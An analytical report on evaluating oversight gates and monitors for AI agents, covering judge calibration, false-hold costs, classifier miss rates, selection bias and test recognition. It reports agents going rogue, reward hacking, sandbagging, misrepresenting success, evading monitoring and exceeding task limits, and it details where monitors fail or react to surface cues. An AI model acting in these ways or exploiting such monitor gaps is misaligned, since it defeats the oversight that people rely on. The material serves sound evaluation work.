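Here s is the share of harmful episodes that the judge marks as harmful, and t is the share of safe episodes that it marks as safe. With s = 1 and t = 0.98, the formula corrects a measured rate of 2.98% to the true rate of 1%.

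Evaluators often estimate s and t once and reuse them for every agent. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) explain in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* that this can fail because a judge's accuracy may depend on features such as episode length, and different agents produce different episodes. They cite an earlier analysis in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of web agents' successes in the shortest third of episodes, but 18% to 48% in the longest third. Oversight also changes episodes by adding refusals and retries, so the problem can arise even between two arms that use the same agent.

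Ameur and colleagues derive the resulting error for success rates, and the same algebra applies to harm. If the true rate is θ, and s₀ and t₀ are the values from the original calibration, the corrected rate is wrong by

[θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1)

When harm is rare, 1 − θ is close to 1, so errors on safe episodes matter most. If θ is 1% and t falls from 0.98 to 0.97, the corrected rate is about 2% instead of 1%.

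Their remedy is to have people label a random sample of each agent's own episodes. A statistical model predicts every episode's label from the judge's verdict and the features of the episode. Each episode has a known probability of human review, and where a reviewer's label differs from the prediction, the evaluator corrects the prediction by the difference divided by that probability. In a 10% audit, each difference counts ten times, to represent the episodes that nobody reviewed. The resulting estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, provided that the human labels are correct and the model did not learn from the label it is predicting.

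In simulations with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that the standard correction was wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random audits, the average error was below 0.3 points for every agent. The data were partly synthetic and concerned success rates, so the method still needs testing with live judges and rare harms. A single audit can be much less accurate than the average over many. In a related simulation with 12% audits, the typical error was about 2 points, which is too large to measure a 1% harm rate.

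When harms are rare, it makes sense to review suspicious episodes at a higher rate than the rest. Suppose 100 of 10,000 episodes are harmful, and the judge marks 80 of them along with 198 safe ones. Reviewers read all 278 marked episodes and a random tenth of the other 9,722. They find the 80 marked harms and, on average, 2 of the 20 that the judge missed. Each of those 2 counts ten times, so the estimate averages 80 + 20 = 100 harms. The audit adds a standard error of about 13 harms, or 0.13 percentage points. Reviewing the same number of episodes chosen entirely at random would double that error.

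If the reviewers found no harm in the 972 unmarked episodes they read, then by the rule of three, the harm rate in the unmarked group could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 30 missed harms.

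## What false holds cost

An oversight architecture can lower the harm rate and still not be worth running, because it may interrupt too much harmless work. Every false hold causes some delay while the agent waits or looks for another way. If the gate refers the action to a person, the hold also takes up the reviewer's time. Sometimes the agent gives up on a task it could have finished. A false hold can also cause harm, for example by stopping an agent from installing a security patch or sending an ambulance. Users who meet too many false holds may switch the oversight off.

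### Net benefit per action

Whether a gate is worth its false holds depends on how common harmful actions are and how much each kind of error costs. If an evaluator expresses harm and interruptions in the same unit, such as dollars or minutes of work, then

net benefit per action = b(1 − m)H − (1 − b)fC

The base rate b is the share of proposals in real use that are harmful, m is the miss rate and f is the false-hold rate. H is the harm averted by stopping one harmful action, and C is the average cost of one false hold. The gate breaks even when the two terms are equal:

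b / (1 − b) = fC / [(1 − m)H]

If harmful actions are rarer than this, the gate costs more than it saves.

The idea comes from medicine, where Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision-curve analysis in 2006 to work out whether using a prediction model does patients more good than harm. For example, a model that recommends biopsies finds some cancers but also sends some healthy people for a needless procedure. Net benefit is the number of cancers found minus the weighted number of needless biopsies. The weight is one divided by the number of needless biopsies a patient would accept to find one cancer. For a gate, the weight is C/H. If H is 100 times C, the gate should hold any action with more than a 1 in 101 chance of being harmful. People disagree about the weight, so a decision curve plots net benefit over a range of weights, alongside the results of treating everybody and treating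 nobody.

The formula assumes that every harmful action the gate catches would otherwise have caused harm, and that the agent doesn't then cause the harm some other way. If only half of the gate's catches prevent harm, as the stress test with Llama 3.1 suggests can happen, the first term halves and the break-even base rate roughly doubles. An evaluator who has run the tasks with and without the gate can avoid these assumptions by counting per task and replacing b(1 − m) with the measured marginal benefit.

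### Auto mode's fast and slow passes

The error rates that Anthropic published in March 2026 for auto mode's classifier show the value of its slower second pass. The last three rows of the table apply the rates for false holds and overeager actions to an invented case, in which one action in 1,000 is harmful and H is 100 times C. If a false hold wastes two minutes of work, H is equivalent to a little over three hours of work.

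| | Fast pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| False-hold rate, 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Precision | 1.1% | 17% |
| Net benefit per 1,000 actions | 8.5C | 79C |
| Break-even base rate | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 20,750 |

*Precision* is the share of held actions that were really harmful:

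precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

In 1,000 actions, the two passes together catch an average of 0.83 harmful actions and wrongly hold 4 harmless ones, so precision is 0.83/4.83, or about 17%. About five out of six holds are mistakes, but the gate is still worth having because each catch is worth 100 false holds.

The slower pass released about 95% of the harmless actions that the fast pass had flagged, but also 11% of the harmful ones. That is a good trade in this example and a bad one if the harm is severe enough. With one harmful action in 1,000, the option with the highest net benefit is:

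| Value of averting one harm | Best option |
|---|---|
| Less than 5C | No gate |
| 5C to 780C | Both passes |
| 780C to 13,850C | Fast pass alone |
| More than 13,850C | Hold every action for human review |

The last row assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake, and Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers gives good reason to doubt that. The fast pass may also look better here than it would in practice. It would wrongly hold about 17 of every 200 actions it checked, and if more than 11% of users switched it off because of this, it would prevent less harm than the two passes together.

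Even with both passes, the chance of at least one false hold in 200 checked actions is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because the classifier by default trusts only the code repository the user is working in. A project that relies on other company servers may trigger it repeatedly until somebody adds those servers to the classifier's settings. Such clustering would leave more sessions with no false holds and a few with many.

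The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, which Anthropic took from sessions where an employee or a later check had caught the problem. The true rate for such actions could easily be from 9% to 30%, but across that range the break-even point would move only between 1 in 22,750 and 1 in 17,500. The false-hold rate matters much more, and it covers only the work of Anthropic employees. If the rate were 2% at another company, the break-even point would be 1 in 4,150.

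### How retries change the cost

Because auto mode lets a refused agent try again, a false hold usually costs one retry, according to Anthropic, whereas ending the session each time would make long tasks impractical. The saving is easy to express:

C = R + qA

R is the time a retry takes, q is the chance that the agent still fails to finish the work, and A is the time lost when that happens. If a retry takes one minute, an abandoned session wastes an hour, and one false hold in ten still ends in abandonment, then C is 7 minutes instead of 60. For a harm equivalent to 6,000 lost minutes, the break-even base rate for auto mode falls from 1 in 20,750 to about 1 in 178,000.

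The saving depends on q, which Anthropic does not quantify. q can be very high. In the experiment by Ahad and colleagues, all nine false holds left the user without the result. False holds also do more harm when no user is present, because auto mode then ends the process after three refusals in a row instead of asking for help. An agent's next attempt often resembles its last, so one false hold makes another more likely. Three in a row are therefore more likely than a 0.4% rate would imply if false holds were independent.

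Retries also give an agent another chance to carry out a harmful proposal. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied how the wording of a refusal affects what a model does next. Four small models proposed changes to database records, such as deleting a file that nothing used. Each record then changed in a way that made the proposed action unsafe, and a guard blocked it. The table shows how often the models tried the same unsafe action again.

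| What the agent received after the block | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| Notice that the record's version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% |
| The same notice, with the current record | 26.6% |
| Notice that a safety condition had failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Notice of which condition had failed, with its current value | 1.6% |

A guard that checks exact conditions will block the retry too, so bad wording mostly wastes time. But a monitor that makes mistakes gives the agent another chance with every retry. If the monitor misses 17% of harmful proposals and judges each one independently, an agent that tries twice will get at least one through 31% of the time.

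### Precision at realistic base rates

The same monitor can have high precision in a test and very low precision in use, because tests usually contain far more harm. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, tested detectors on simulated episodes of coding agents, some of which "go rogue" by stealing data, for example, or giving themselves extra privileges. They measured error rates on 108 rogue and 108 harmless episodes, then calculated precision for a larger test set in which 8.1% of the episodes were rogue. Here are the results for three detectors, with precision also calculated for two other base rates:

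| Detector | Rogue episodes caught | Harmless episodes flagged | Precision at 50% rogue | Precision at 8.1% | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 94% | 60% | 1.7% |
| o4-mini as judge | 88% | 0.9% | 99% | 90% | 8.9% |
| 847 text-matching rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 53% | 8.9% | 0.1% |

GPT-4.1-mini was the main judge in the study and caught the most rogue episodes. If one episode in 1,000 were rogue, it would raise about 59 false alarms for every real one.

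Felicia and colleagues consider 8.1% conservative because failure rates on other benchmarks are 24% or higher. But the designers of those benchmarks set out to provoke failures, so the rate in real use could easily be much lower.

The false-alarm rates are also less certain than they look. The 0.9% for o4-mini comes from one flagged episode out of 108, so the true rate could be as high as 5%. On a different set of 1,278 episodes, GPT-4.1-mini flagged 36.4% of harmless episodes and caught 62% of rogue ones, which would lower its precision to 13% at the 8.1% base rate. The text-matching rules did much better on this set, flagging 18.6% of harmless episodes. Felicia and colleagues explain that these episodes came from the templates they had used to develop the rules, which accounts for the rules' better results, but it is less clear why the same templates were so hard for a language model.

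These rates are per episode, while auto mode's are per action, so they are not directly comparable. The episodes averaged 12.7 steps. If auto mode's classifier checked every step and its errors were independent, a false-hold rate of 0.4% per action would mean a false hold in about 5% of episodes, close to the 5.6% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Counting by episode can also hide false holds. The text-matching rules raised an alarm in 86% of the rogue episodes, but on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong. Scoring by episode counts these early alarms as catches. Such an alarm prevents the harm only if the gate ends the episode, and then only by luck. If the gate lets the agent continue, the alarm is a false hold and the harmful step is still to come.

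Evidence about base rates in real use is scarce. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2% of them and of evading monitoring in about the same share. If each affected session contained one such action among 200, the base rate for each behaviour would be one in 10,000 actions. At that rate, auto mode's precision would be about 2%, and with H at 100 times C, false holds would cancel about half of the benefit. This calculation is only an illustration, since auto mode isn't designed to catch an agent that exaggerates its success.

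Better detection doesn't necessarily reduce the number of false alarms. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) published a collection of agent records that includes *reward hacking*, where an agent cheats to get a good score, and *sandbagging*, where it deliberately underperforms. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs. Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. But if one run in 1,000 is bad and the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, catching every bad run instead of 80% of them only raises precision, the share of flagged runs that are actually bad, from 1.6% to 2.0%. Even then, reviewers would still read about 50 false alarms for every real case.

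Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not practical where catching nearly every case is essential, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. If misbehaviour is rare, however, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can make that estimate badly wrong.

Two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the records. A live gate needs a rule for when its monitor refuses. If the gate holds the action, every refusal on harmless work becomes a false hold.

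### Lost tasks and lost time

A false-hold rate doesn't distinguish an interruption that costs a few seconds from one that ruins a day's work. A more direct measure is how many harmless tasks the agent still finishes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, used this measure for agents that control a simulated household robot. They gave the agents 300 safe tasks, and 300 unsafe instructions that attackers had disguised in five ways. These are some of the results with GPT-4o as the agent:

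| Guardrail | Unsafe instructions that caused the hazard | Safe tasks interrupted | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | None | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading the plan | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard, reading the plan | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

Without a guardrail, the agent completed 64.8% of the safe tasks. Interrupting a task that would have failed anyway doesn't lower that rate. If a guardrail interrupted tasks at random and every interruption ended the task, the completion rate would be 64.8% × (1 − f), where f is the share of safe tasks interrupted. This formula predicts 50.7% for Llama Guard and 44.6% for EMBGuard, both close to the real results. For RoboSafe it predicts only 5.8%, about half the real rate. RoboSafe can give the agent a corrective action instead of stopping it,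 which may have let some interrupted tasks finish.

The choice between guardrails depends on how common unsafe instructions are. Compared with AgentSpec, RoboSafe prevents about 30 more hazards per 100 unsafe instructions but loses 52 more completed tasks per 100 safe ones. If half of all instructions were unsafe, RoboSafe would be better if preventing a hazard was worth at least 1.8 completed tasks. If 1% were unsafe, preventing a hazard would have to be worth about 174 completed tasks. Wang and colleagues rank RoboSafe last by averaging five scores with equal weights, but equal weights are no more neutral than any other assumption about how much each score matters.

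Guardrails also take time to run. Safe tasks took 4.45 times as long with RoboSafe as with no guardrail, and its checks alone added about 23 seconds per task. This kind of delay affects every action that a guardrail checks, including those it allows, so the formula needs another term:

net benefit per action = b(1 − m)H − (1 − b)fC − k

Here k is the cost of checking one action. If a check by auto mode takes one second and a false hold takes up five minutes, k is 0.0033C. This is nearly as much as the cost of false holds per action, 0.004C, and including it raises the break-even base rate from 1 in 20,750 to about 1 in 11,300.

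Total running time can hide the time a guardrail's checks add, because an episode ends early when the guardrail stops it. With one version of EMBGuard, safe tasks took 4% less time than with no guardrail. Timing the checks separately is better, as is comparing only the tasks that the agent finishes both with and without the guardrail.

### Approval requests and needless blocks

When a gate asks a person to approve actions, the number of requests is a simple measure of the burden. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) applied several gates to records of an agent doing office tasks and customer service, including 1,209 harmless runs with 8,761 tool calls. One gate asked for approval of every action that changed something. Another, the session guard, asked about actions that it could not fully undo or that might send out data the agent had read earlier.

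| Gate | Requests in harmless runs | Requests per harmless run | Attack actions that triggered a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about high-severity actions only | 1,087 | 0.90 | 9 of 29 |
| Asks about every change | 1,895 | 1.57 | 18 of 29 |
| Session guard | 1,904 | 1.57 | 29 of 29 |

The session guard covered 11 more attack actions with only nine more requests. Covering all 11 depends on treating web page visits as possible data leaks, so the result may not apply to other kinds of attack. The session guard would also have held about 22% of all calls in harmless runs. That is far higher than auto mode's false-hold rate of 0.4%, though the two rates come from different work.

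Counting requests doesn't measure how much time people spend on them, because a person may approve one in a second and spend ten minutes on another. The count also comes from replay, so it can't measure how much work would have been lost if people had refused some requests.

Another approach is to create pairs of situations that look alike but differ in whether the action is safe. In the database experiment by Zheng and colleagues, an agent reads a record and plans an action, and then another user changes the record before the agent acts. For example, the agent plans to release a dataset that has passed its checks. If somebody updates an audit note, the release is still safe, but if the dataset has since failed a check, it isn't. Three guards handled these changes differently:

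| When the guard blocks | Harmless changes that led to a block | Actions completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| After any change anywhere in the database | 100% | 29.0% |
| After any change to the record in question | 80% | 38.1% |
| Only if a listed safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the three guards let through an unsafe action in the main trials, although 45.5% of actions were unsafe without a guard, so they would have scored the same on a test of safety alone. But the guard with no false holds relied on a complete list of safety conditions. In a test of five hazards that were not on the list, it missed all five, while the other two guards each caught three.

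The number of needless blocks also depended on what other programs were doing. With 16 other programs changing records, the researchers raised the share of harmless changes from 10% to 70%. The share of all attempts needlessly blocked by the guard that reacted to any change in the record then rose from 4.8% to 45.5%. A company that tests such a guard on a quiet system could badly underestimate how often it will block actions needlessly on a busy one.

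### When refusing is the dangerous choice

In some jobs, a single false hold can do more harm than the gate is meant to prevent. *SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) tests agents that handle emergency calls and public alerts in a simulation. Each scenario has one penalty for failing to act in a real emergency and another for acting without good reason, such as sending a false alert. An agent's score is its average penalty over all scenarios, so lower is better.

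One study compared agents with no defence, agents prompted not to act when in doubt, and agents with a gate. The gate sent important actions to a human only if the incoming text contained signs of manipulation.

| Agent | Average cost: no defence, cautious prompt, gate | Emergencies missed: no defence, cautious prompt, gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.85, 1.33, 0.66 | 37.5%, 65.0%, 35.0% |
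| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.00, 1.80, 1.00 | 44.4%, 100%, 44.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.00, 1.60, 0.60 | 62.5%, 100%, 37.5% |

Attacks succeeded against the undefended agents at most 3.7% of the time, so the cautious prompt could prevent very little harm, and it made the agents miss many more emergencies. The gate did much better, but Yusuf and colleagues attribute the drop in missed emergencies to the instructions that came with it, which marked the text the agent shouldn't trust. The drop for GPT-5 may also be chance, because the percentages fit a sample of eight emergencies, of which the agent missed five without the gate and three with it.

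The cloud service that ran GPT-5 had its own content filter, which wasn't being tested but also caused false holds. It blocked some genuine emergencies before the model saw them. Counting these raises the share of missed emergencies from 62.5% to 66.7% with no defence, and from 37.5% to 44.4% with the gate.

The ranking of the defences depends on the penalties Yusuf and colleagues chose. They plan to have a panel calibrate these and to test other ratios. The ranking also depends on what happens after an agent hands a case to a human. Unless a scenario explicitly accepts a handover, the score counts it as a missed emergency, even though the cautious prompt told agents to hand over doubtful cases. In a control room where someone could take over and send help within a minute, the cautious prompt might do far less damage than these scores suggest.

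## How the choice of test scenarios biases the result

A marginal benefit is an average over the scenarios in a test, and evaluators rarely pick those at random. They look for scenarios in which the agent goes wrong, since a guard has nothing to prevent when the agent behaves well. This greatly reduces the number of runs needed, but it can make a useless guard look excellent if done carelessly. The measured rates may also differ widely from those in ordinary work, however carefully the scenarios are chosen.

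### Scenarios chosen because the agent failed

Suppose a company has 1,000 scenarios, and its agent has a 10% chance of causing harm each time it runs one. The company runs them all once, finds harm in about 100 and keeps those 100 as its test set. It then installs a guard that does nothing and runs the 100 scenarios again. The chance of harm is still 10%, so about 10 of them end in harm. Harm appears to have fallen from 100 cases to 10, and the company wrongly concludes that its guard prevents 90% of harm.

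This is *regression to the mean*. The 100 scenarios were no more dangerous than the other 900, and the agent caused harm in them by chance. Using the first runs only to choose the scenarios, then running the agent again with and without the guard, fixes the problem. The unguarded agent would then cause harm in about 10 of the 100 scenarios, like the guarded one, and the measured benefit would be about zero.

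Real scenarios differ in how dangerous they are, which shrinks the error without removing it. If p is the chance of harm in a scenario, and an evaluator keeps the scenarios that went wrong once, their expected harm rate in a fresh run is

E[p²] / E[p]

where E is the average over all the original scenarios. Suppose the agent has a 55% chance of harm in 100 scenarios and a 5% chance in the other 900. The average is still 10%, but the results change:

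| | Every scenario at 10% | 100 at 55%, 900 at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful scenarios in the first run, kept for the test | 100 | 100 |
| Harm in a fresh run of those 100 | 10 | 32.5 |
| Apparent reduction from a useless guard | 90% | 67.5% |
| Harm in a fresh run of the 900 discarded scenarios | 90 | 67.5 |

Fresh runs make the comparison fair for the chosen scenarios, but most of the harm in a new run of the full thousand would come from the scenarios that the company discarded. In the mixed case, a guard that halved harm everywhere would reduce the harm rate by about 16 percentage points on the chosen scenarios and 5 points on the full thousand. To estimate the reduction on the full thousand, the company can also run a random sample of the discarded scenarios, then weight the results for the chosen and discarded groups by the number of scenarios in each full group.

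The same effect can make a revised guard look better than it is. In August 2026 Anthropic described a retest of auto mode by Apollo Research, a safety company, using attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The revised classifier caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed. Some of that could be luck if the classifier doesn't always decide the same way. But Anthropic also reported that the revised classifier missed about 2% of the attacks that the old one had caught. If the old classifier missed 12% of these attacks, as it did across the whole exercise, the revised one gained about 6 attacks in every 100 and lost fewer than 2. Rerunning an unchanged classifier would produce equal gains and losses on average, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

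Published accidents are another common source of scenarios. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 69 kinds of task, each based on a public source such as an incident report or a security advisory. The benchmark runs agents afresh on these tasks, so it avoids regression to the mean. However, an incident report shows that an operation can go wrong but not how often it does, and nobody publishes a report when the same operation goes well.

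### Easy cases and noticed cases

Medical researchers call a related problem *spectrum bias*. A cancer test looks accurate if researchers try it on patients with large tumours and on healthy volunteers. In a clinic, it misses more of the small tumours and raises more false alarms among people with other illnesses of the same organ. Spectrum bias changes the test's error rates, whereas a low base rate affects only its precision.

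Suppose a monitor misses 5% of blatant harmful actions and 60% of subtle ones. In a test where 90% of the harmful actions are blatant, its miss rate is 10.5%. If only 40% are blatant in real use, its miss rate there is 38%.

In its March 2026 results for auto mode, Anthropic reported separate miss rates for 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The miss rate for the real actions was 17%, which Anthropic called "the honest number". Pooling the two sets would have given a miss rate of about 6% and hidden the difference between them.

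Even so, the 52 actions were not a random sample of overeager actions, because an employee or a later check had caught each one. Actions that people overlook may also be harder for a classifier to catch. Suppose 60 of 100 harmful actions are blatant and 40 are subtle. Employees notice 90% of the blatant actions and 20% of the subtle ones, while the classifier misses 10% of the blatant actions and 50% of the subtle ones. The classifier's miss rate would be 15% on the 62 actions employees noticed and 26% on all 100.

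Anthropic also used its collection of real overeager actions to tune the fast pass and to choose which parts of the record the classifier reads. If developers keep the version that scores best on a set of cases and report that score, part of it is luck, as with the company's 100 scenarios. Testing the final version on new actions would remove this error, but Anthropic had few extra ones because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to record it.

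### The independent stress test of auto mode

The 81% miss rate that Ji and colleagues measured is almost five times Anthropic's 17%. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do 128 routine maintenance tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many items they covered and whether they concerned high-impact systems. The items the agent was allowed to change sat next to very similar ones it had to leave alone. For example, the names of two jobs differed by a single letter.

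The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe:

| | Unsafe actions | Let through | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier checked the action | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| Action skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| **Total** | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The 51 actions were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes the same exemption in a later version of Claude Code. In the stress test, project files listed jobs or stored objects, so changing an entry counted as changing the job or object itself. That is realistic for a company that keeps the settings of its live systems in project files, but elsewhere editing such a list might do nothing.

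If the classifier had missed only 17% of the unsafe actions it checked, the exempt edits would still have raised the overall miss rate to 47%. If it had also checked the edits and missed them as often as it missed the other unsafe actions, the overall rate would have been 70%. The exemption therefore accounts for between 11 and 30 points of the 64-point gap, depending on the calculation. The harder scenarios and any other differences between the two tests account for the rest.

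The false holds also suggest that the scenarios were harder. The classifier held 32% of the safe actions it checked, compared with 0.4% in the ordinary work of Anthropic's employees. It also missed more harmful actions. Both errors rose, as you would expect when safe and unsafe actions look alike, whereas a classifier that was only too lenient would have held fewer safe actions.

The 81% also depends on the mix of tasks in the stress test. Clearing out stored files made up 84 of the 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode missed 93% of them, compared with 53% for cancelling jobs. Giving the four kinds of task equal weight would lower the overall miss rate to about 75%. Anthropic's 17% comes from the 52 curated actions, although Ji and colleagues describe it as a rate on production traffic. Neither figure therefore estimates how often auto mode misses harmful actions in ordinary use.

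### Flagged sessions and users who choose their own mode

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions has the advantage of using real sessions rather than invented scenarios. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode ones. But the flagging and the users' choice of mode could both bias the comparison, and the sessions came only from accounts that let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The percentages count harm graded 7 or above, such as deleting rows from a live database, and the gap between the modes appeared at every level of severity.

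Auto mode lets the agent work longer without a break, and longer sessions contain more actions that might trigger a flag. If Anthropic's safety pipeline flagged more harmless auto mode sessions for this reason, that would lower the 2.4%. Anthropic could let readers check this by publishing the number of sessions in each mode and the share the pipeline flagged.

Users also chose their own mode. Suppose serious unrequested harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions that involve live production systems and in 1% of other flagged sessions, whichever mode the user is in. If production work made up 59% of flagged manual sessions and 16% of flagged auto mode sessions, the harm rates would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though auto mode prevented nothing. These shares are invented, but a difference in this direction is plausible because Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes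 changes to production systems by hand. Users who followed that advice would have done their riskiest work in manual mode.

Repeating the comparison now would not solve the problem. Auto mode was optional in May and June but is now the default, so most people in manual mode today either chose it or do work that comes with stricter rules. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, for example, describes a configuration for work under the US health privacy law that starts in manual mode. A better method would be to assign new accounts a starting mode at random and compare the two groups, counting every session under its account's starting mode. Users could still switch, which would reduce the measured difference, but their choices would no longer determine their group.

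### Guards that react to surface features

Scenarios from one source tend to share incidental features, and a guard may react to those instead of the danger. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, looked for such features in records derived from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark that Ray used. In these records, a tag surrounds the text an attacker planted. The tag appeared in the history of all 352 unsafe actions but only 321 of the 868 safe ones. A rule that checked only whether the history contained the tag would therefore hold every unsafe action and 37% of the safe ones.

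Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a guard, held 74% of the safe actions with the tag and 0.4% of those without it. That doesn't prove the tag was responsible, because the tagged records also contain real attacks. The researchers therefore edited the records of 64 tagged actions, half of them safe. In one version, they replaced the tag with another that labelled the text as untrusted external content. In a second, they replaced the tool names with meaningless codes but kept the descriptions. In a third, the placebo, they changed only the spacing. Haiku judged each version three times, with the versions mixed together.

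| Version of the record | Safe actions held | Unsafe actions held |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | 100% |
| Different tag | 36% | 100% |
| Coded tool names | 76% | 100% |
| Different spacing | 50% | 100% |

Two changes in how the same actions were presented moved the false-hold rate from 53% to 36% or 76%. The guard's reaction may have been reasonable, since the new tag states more clearly where the text came from, and a tool with a meaningless name could seem suspicious. Still, an evaluator who published any one of these rates as a property of the guard would mislead an operator whose records look different. The effect also depends on the model. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the guard, the new tag made no difference on average, and the coded names raised the share of all actions held by only 1 percentage point.

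Tool names can also reveal the right answer. Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a rule that used only the tool's name and assigned the label that tool usually had. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful actions caught and has a maximum of 1, was 0.90 when the rule had seen examples from every domain. The score fell to 0.50 when they tested the rule on an entire domain, such as banking, that it had not seen. A guard trained on such data could fail in the same way at a company with different tools. Testing on unseen domains exposes this problem, which is missed when the same episodes are split at random into training and test sets.

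A high F1 score may also come from the mix of cases. In a second set of records, 72% of the actions were unsafe, so a guard that held every action would score 0.84. The harmful episodes were also longer, averaging 7.3 actions against 1.7 in the harmless ones. Counting each episode equally instead of each action lowered the score of the trained guard TS-Guard from 0.90 to 0.72.

### Agents that recognise a test

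An agent may behave differently if it realises it is being tested, and many models can tell. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 of real use and asked which was which. Each model judged a randomly chosen test record more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. This measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, and they may not consider the question while working.

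Some tests are recognizable as tests because their surroundings look artificial. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario and plays the user and the environment for the model under test. They paired each test record with a real one and asked a judge model which was real. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the test record as the real one, so 50% would mean the judge did no better than guessing. In scenarios that tempted a coding agent to cheat, the rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the researchers supplied real system prompts, tool definitions and code.

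The more realistic tests did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. This is mildly reassuring about the older tests, although the agent could still have recognised most of the new ones as tests. The sample of real records was also small, and one set consisted of 25 of the first author's own sessions.

Realistic surroundings help less when the task itself is suspicious. Kissane and colleagues tested a scenario in which a model learns that it is about to be shut down and can prevent it. Adding real resources to the original scenario left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the resources to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real but harmful conversations for tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that the plausibility of the task mattered more than the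 realism of the scenario. This makes oversight harder to measure, because a guard's benefit comes from the dangerous situations that look most like tests.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes an agent's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control simulated robots, 24% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's episodes were unsafe when its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and 39% when it did not. The more obvious tests may also have been easier, so this doesn't show that recognition caused the difference. Recognition can also make an agent bolder. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes a model that concluded it was in an artificial test of its abilities and then tried methods outside the limits of its task. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. One group found that stated awareness had little effect on the answers of open-weight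 models, while another found that it increased refusals in the model Kimi K2.5. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which changing a model's awareness directly shifted its behaviour, though the size and direction of the shift varied between models.

The problem remains even when both arms run the same scenarios. Suppose an agent causes harm in 4% of real tasks of some kind, a guard prevents three quarters of that harm, and the agent causes no harm whenever it recognises a test.

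| | Harm at baseline | Harm with guard | Marginal benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 4% | 1% | 3 points |
| Agent recognises half of the tests in both arms | 2% | 0.5% | 1.5 points |
| Agent recognises half at baseline and 80% with the guard | 2% | 0.2% | 1.8 points |
| The same recognition rates, but the guard does nothing | 2% | 0.8% | 1.2 points |

Equal recognition of the test in both arms halves the measured benefit but leaves the risk ratio at 0.25. The ratio would also change if the agent mainly recognised the blatant scenarios, because the remaining harm would be harder for the guard to catch. Unequal recognition is worse because it can make a useless guard appear to help. This could easily happen if the guard's refusals and warnings make the surroundings look artificial. If recognition instead makes the agent bolder, the measured baseline harm rate will be too high and the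 measured benefit will usually be too large.

An evaluator can look for signs that the agent recognises the test more often in one arm than another by removing the guard's messages and asking a judge model to compare each arm's records with records of real use. Reading the agent's reasoning for remarks about tests is a weaker check, because an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Reweighting to match real use

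If the test contains the right types of scenario in the wrong proportions, an evaluator can correct the average. The benefit in real use is

benefit = w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + ... + wₖBₖ

where each B is the measured benefit for one type of scenario and each w is that type's share of tasks in real use. The same weights work for the share of tasks that the guard needlessly interrupts. Here is an invented example with two types:

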